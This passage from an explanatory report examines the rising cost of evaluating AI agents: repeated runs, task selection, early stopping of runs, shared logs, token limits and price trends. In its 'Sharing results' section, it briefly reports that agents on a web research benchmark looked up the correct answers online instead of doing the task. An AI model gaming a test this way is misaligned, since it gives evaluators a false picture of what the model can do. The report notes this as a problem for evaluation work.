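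Repeated runs also measure how consistently an agent succeeds, which a single run cannot. Hugging Face cites a result from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, where performance fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight of eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would pass this stricter test only 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸). It must therefore solve some tasks nearly always and others only occasionally. A company that wants an agent to serve its customers needs to know which tasks the agent solves reliably.

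Each extra run costs as much as the first. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000 instead of $40,000, and eight PaperBench evaluations with the o3-mini judge would cost about $75,000. Hugging Face reports that by April 2026 HAL had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. A cheaper approach is to repeat only close comparisons, since repeats won't change the order of agents that are 30 points apart.

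### Keeping the tasks of middle difficulty

A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, doesn't help rank them. Ndzomga therefore proposed testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. The reasoning comes from the exam theory behind tinyBenchmarks. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, the information the result gives about its ability is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5.

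Ndzomga tested the rule on eight benchmarks with records from 13 to 101 agents each. In each test, Ndzomga applied the rule to some agents' results to choose the tasks, then checked how well those tasks ranked the other agents. The table gives Spearman's correlation between this ranking and the one from the full benchmark, beside the average correlation for random selections of the same size. The savings are calculated as if every task cost the same.

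| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Correlation, middle difficulty | Correlation, random | Saving on a median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | $189 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | $95 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | $70 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 | $44 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | $39 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | $10 |
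| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | not given |

The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a benchmark 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. Hugging Face rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times. The reduction is small compared with the factor of 100 or more that researchers have achieved on short questions. On four of the seven benchmarks, randomly chosen tasks did almost as well as the rule on average, though an unlucky selection could do much worse. On Online Mind2Web, the worst random selection had a correlation of 0.54.

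The correlations are probably somewhat too high as a measure of accuracy, because the full score includes the results on the selected tasks, so luck on those tasks affects both rankings in the same direction. For most of the benchmarks, the full ranking itself is based on one run per agent.

The method has other limits:

- It preserves rankings much better than scores, so it cannot support a claim about how capable an agent is.
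- It failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, because only four of the 65 tasks were of middle difficulty.
- It needs 5 to 10 full runs to start, and about 15 before the selection is stable. On Online Mind2Web, which had 22 agents, using the full test for the first 15 would reduce the saving over all 22 from 68% to about 22%.
- A sudden jump in ability can make the chosen tasks too easy, and someone then has to pay for full runs again.

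### Stopping a run early

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, reduce the cost of each task instead of the number of tasks. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps on further tests that changed nothing. Their method has three parts:

1. Collect past runs by other agents on the same benchmark, with their outcomes.
2. Train two small classifiers on the partial runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. They use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the last edit, and take under a millisecond per step.
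3. Let the new agent work. As soon as either classifier is confident enough, stop the run and record the predicted outcome.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on more than 21,000 runs from three benchmarks, always on an agent left out of the classifiers' training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, they stopped about 35% of the runs early, and 95% of the predictions that led to a stop were correct. This saved 26% of the steps, 33% of the input tokens and 29% of the output tokens. The agents' scores shifted by 1.1 points on average, and only three of the 16 agents moved in the ranking, by one place each.

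Across the three benchmarks, the method saved 13% to 26% of the steps, and 89% to 97% of its predictions were correct. A lower confidence threshold saved up to 63% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified but shifted the scores by 4.1 points. The success classifier was reliable only on that benchmark. On the other two, Shi and colleagues ranked the agents with the failure classifier alone, which can only lower a score. Good agents have more successes that it can mistake for failures. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, the three best agents lost 1.2 to 2.2 points, compared with an average loss of 0.9.

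They intend the method for repeated tests during development and advise full runs for any published score. The method can't help with a new benchmark that has no past runs. Groups could combine it with selecting middle-difficulty tasks, but the savings may not multiply, because the outcomes of those tasks are the hardest to predict.

### Sharing results

If two groups need the same result and one publishes it, their combined cost halves with no loss of accuracy. Hugging Face argues that laboratories, academics, auditors and journalists keep paying for the same tests because most publish only a single accuracy figure, which others cannot build on. It promotes Every Eval Ever, a common format for detailed results.

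Kapoor and colleagues published all of HAL's logs, 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, and Ndzomga's study would have been impossible without shared results for each task. When Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs, they found that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark used to test it, but they had already paid for those runs. Published logs let other people find such faults without running anything. If several groups have tested the same agent, their results can also serve as repeats.

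Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice, so shared results go out of date. Publishing answers is also risky. In eight cases, agents on one web research benchmark found the correct answers online instead of doing the task.

### When a low limit hides ability

All these methods treat the full test as the right one, but most evaluations limit how many tokens an agent may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limit to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models from May 2025 to March 2026 on five benchmarks. Each model made five attempts per task and could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. They told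 the model whether each answer was correct in one condition but not in the other. They also included earlier results from two cybersecurity tests with limits of up to 100 million tokens.

In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. With a limit of 2.5 million, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first.

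Newer models gained the most from high limits, so a fixed limit can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI's estimate of the trend in cybersecurity over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Starace and colleagues gave o1, an older model, 36 hours instead of 12 to work on PaperBench, and its score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

More compute did not help on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Feedback after each answer also makes the test easier than most real work, where nobody confirms which guess is right. Such feedback is more realistic in hacking, since an attacker can see whether an attack has worked.

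With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, one model could use up to 4.3 billion tokens on Terminal-Bench's 86 tasks at five attempts each. HAL used 2.5 billion tokens in total to evaluate nine models on nine benchmarks.

How much to spend on a test depends on the decision it informs. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, notes that a score at one level of spending is enough if the score stops rising early, and that otherwise researchers need to report how it changes with spending. A developer choosing between two prompts can use a low limit if it does not favor either prompt, but a government testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack could draw a dangerously wrong conclusion at the same limit. A classifier that stops runs early has a similar weakness. If it was trained on runs with low limits, it may stop an agent that would have succeeded with more tokens.

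AISI is trying to predict results at high limits from cheaper runs but lists this as an open question. For now, a researcher can run a sample of tasks at two limits and check whether the score still rises at the higher one.

### Cheaper abilities, larger bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026, first posted in November 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens that models used on the three benchmarks. The programming estimate is so uncertain that its error range includes no change in price.

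Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This cost can rise even as tokens get cheaper, because the best models are larger and reason at greater length. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many, the total cost rises tenfold. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

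PaperBench's judges are an example of falling costs. OpenAI's o3-mini came out only weeks after the version of o1 in the test and graded almost as well for a twelfth of the price. Bills from June 2026, which Shi and colleagues took from a public leaderboard, show costs rising. Each figure is for one pass with the same scaffold.

| Model | Commit0 (54 tasks) | GAIA (165 tasks) | SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWT-bench (500 tasks) | All five |
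|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 | $674 | $1,305 | $2,270 | $715 | $735 | $5,699 |
| GPT-5.5 | $300 | $122 | $1,453 | $760 | $460 | $3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $64 | $297 | $641 | $935 | $810 | $2,747 |

Eight passes with Claude 5 would cost about $46,000, more than the whole of HAL did in 2025.

Waiting to run tests saves money but carries a risk. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a $2,829 result would cost $283 to $566 a year later, and many more people could afford to use the same ability, including for harm. For this reason, Cottier (2025) argued in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that someone has to pay for thorough tests while an ability is new, and guessed that they might cost millions of dollars a year.

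### Who can pay

Comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost about $170,000, which few groups outside the large companies can afford. Gundlach and colleagues note that such costs have shifted benchmarking to private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only part of their price data.

Independent testers also depend on the companies they test. HAL, led by researchers at Princeton University, had foundation grants but also received free credits from OpenAI to run OpenAI's models. Anthropic gave AISI early access to one of the models in AISI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI built PaperBench itself. One evaluation costs $9,320, about what OpenAI's median researcher spends on AI in four days at list prices.
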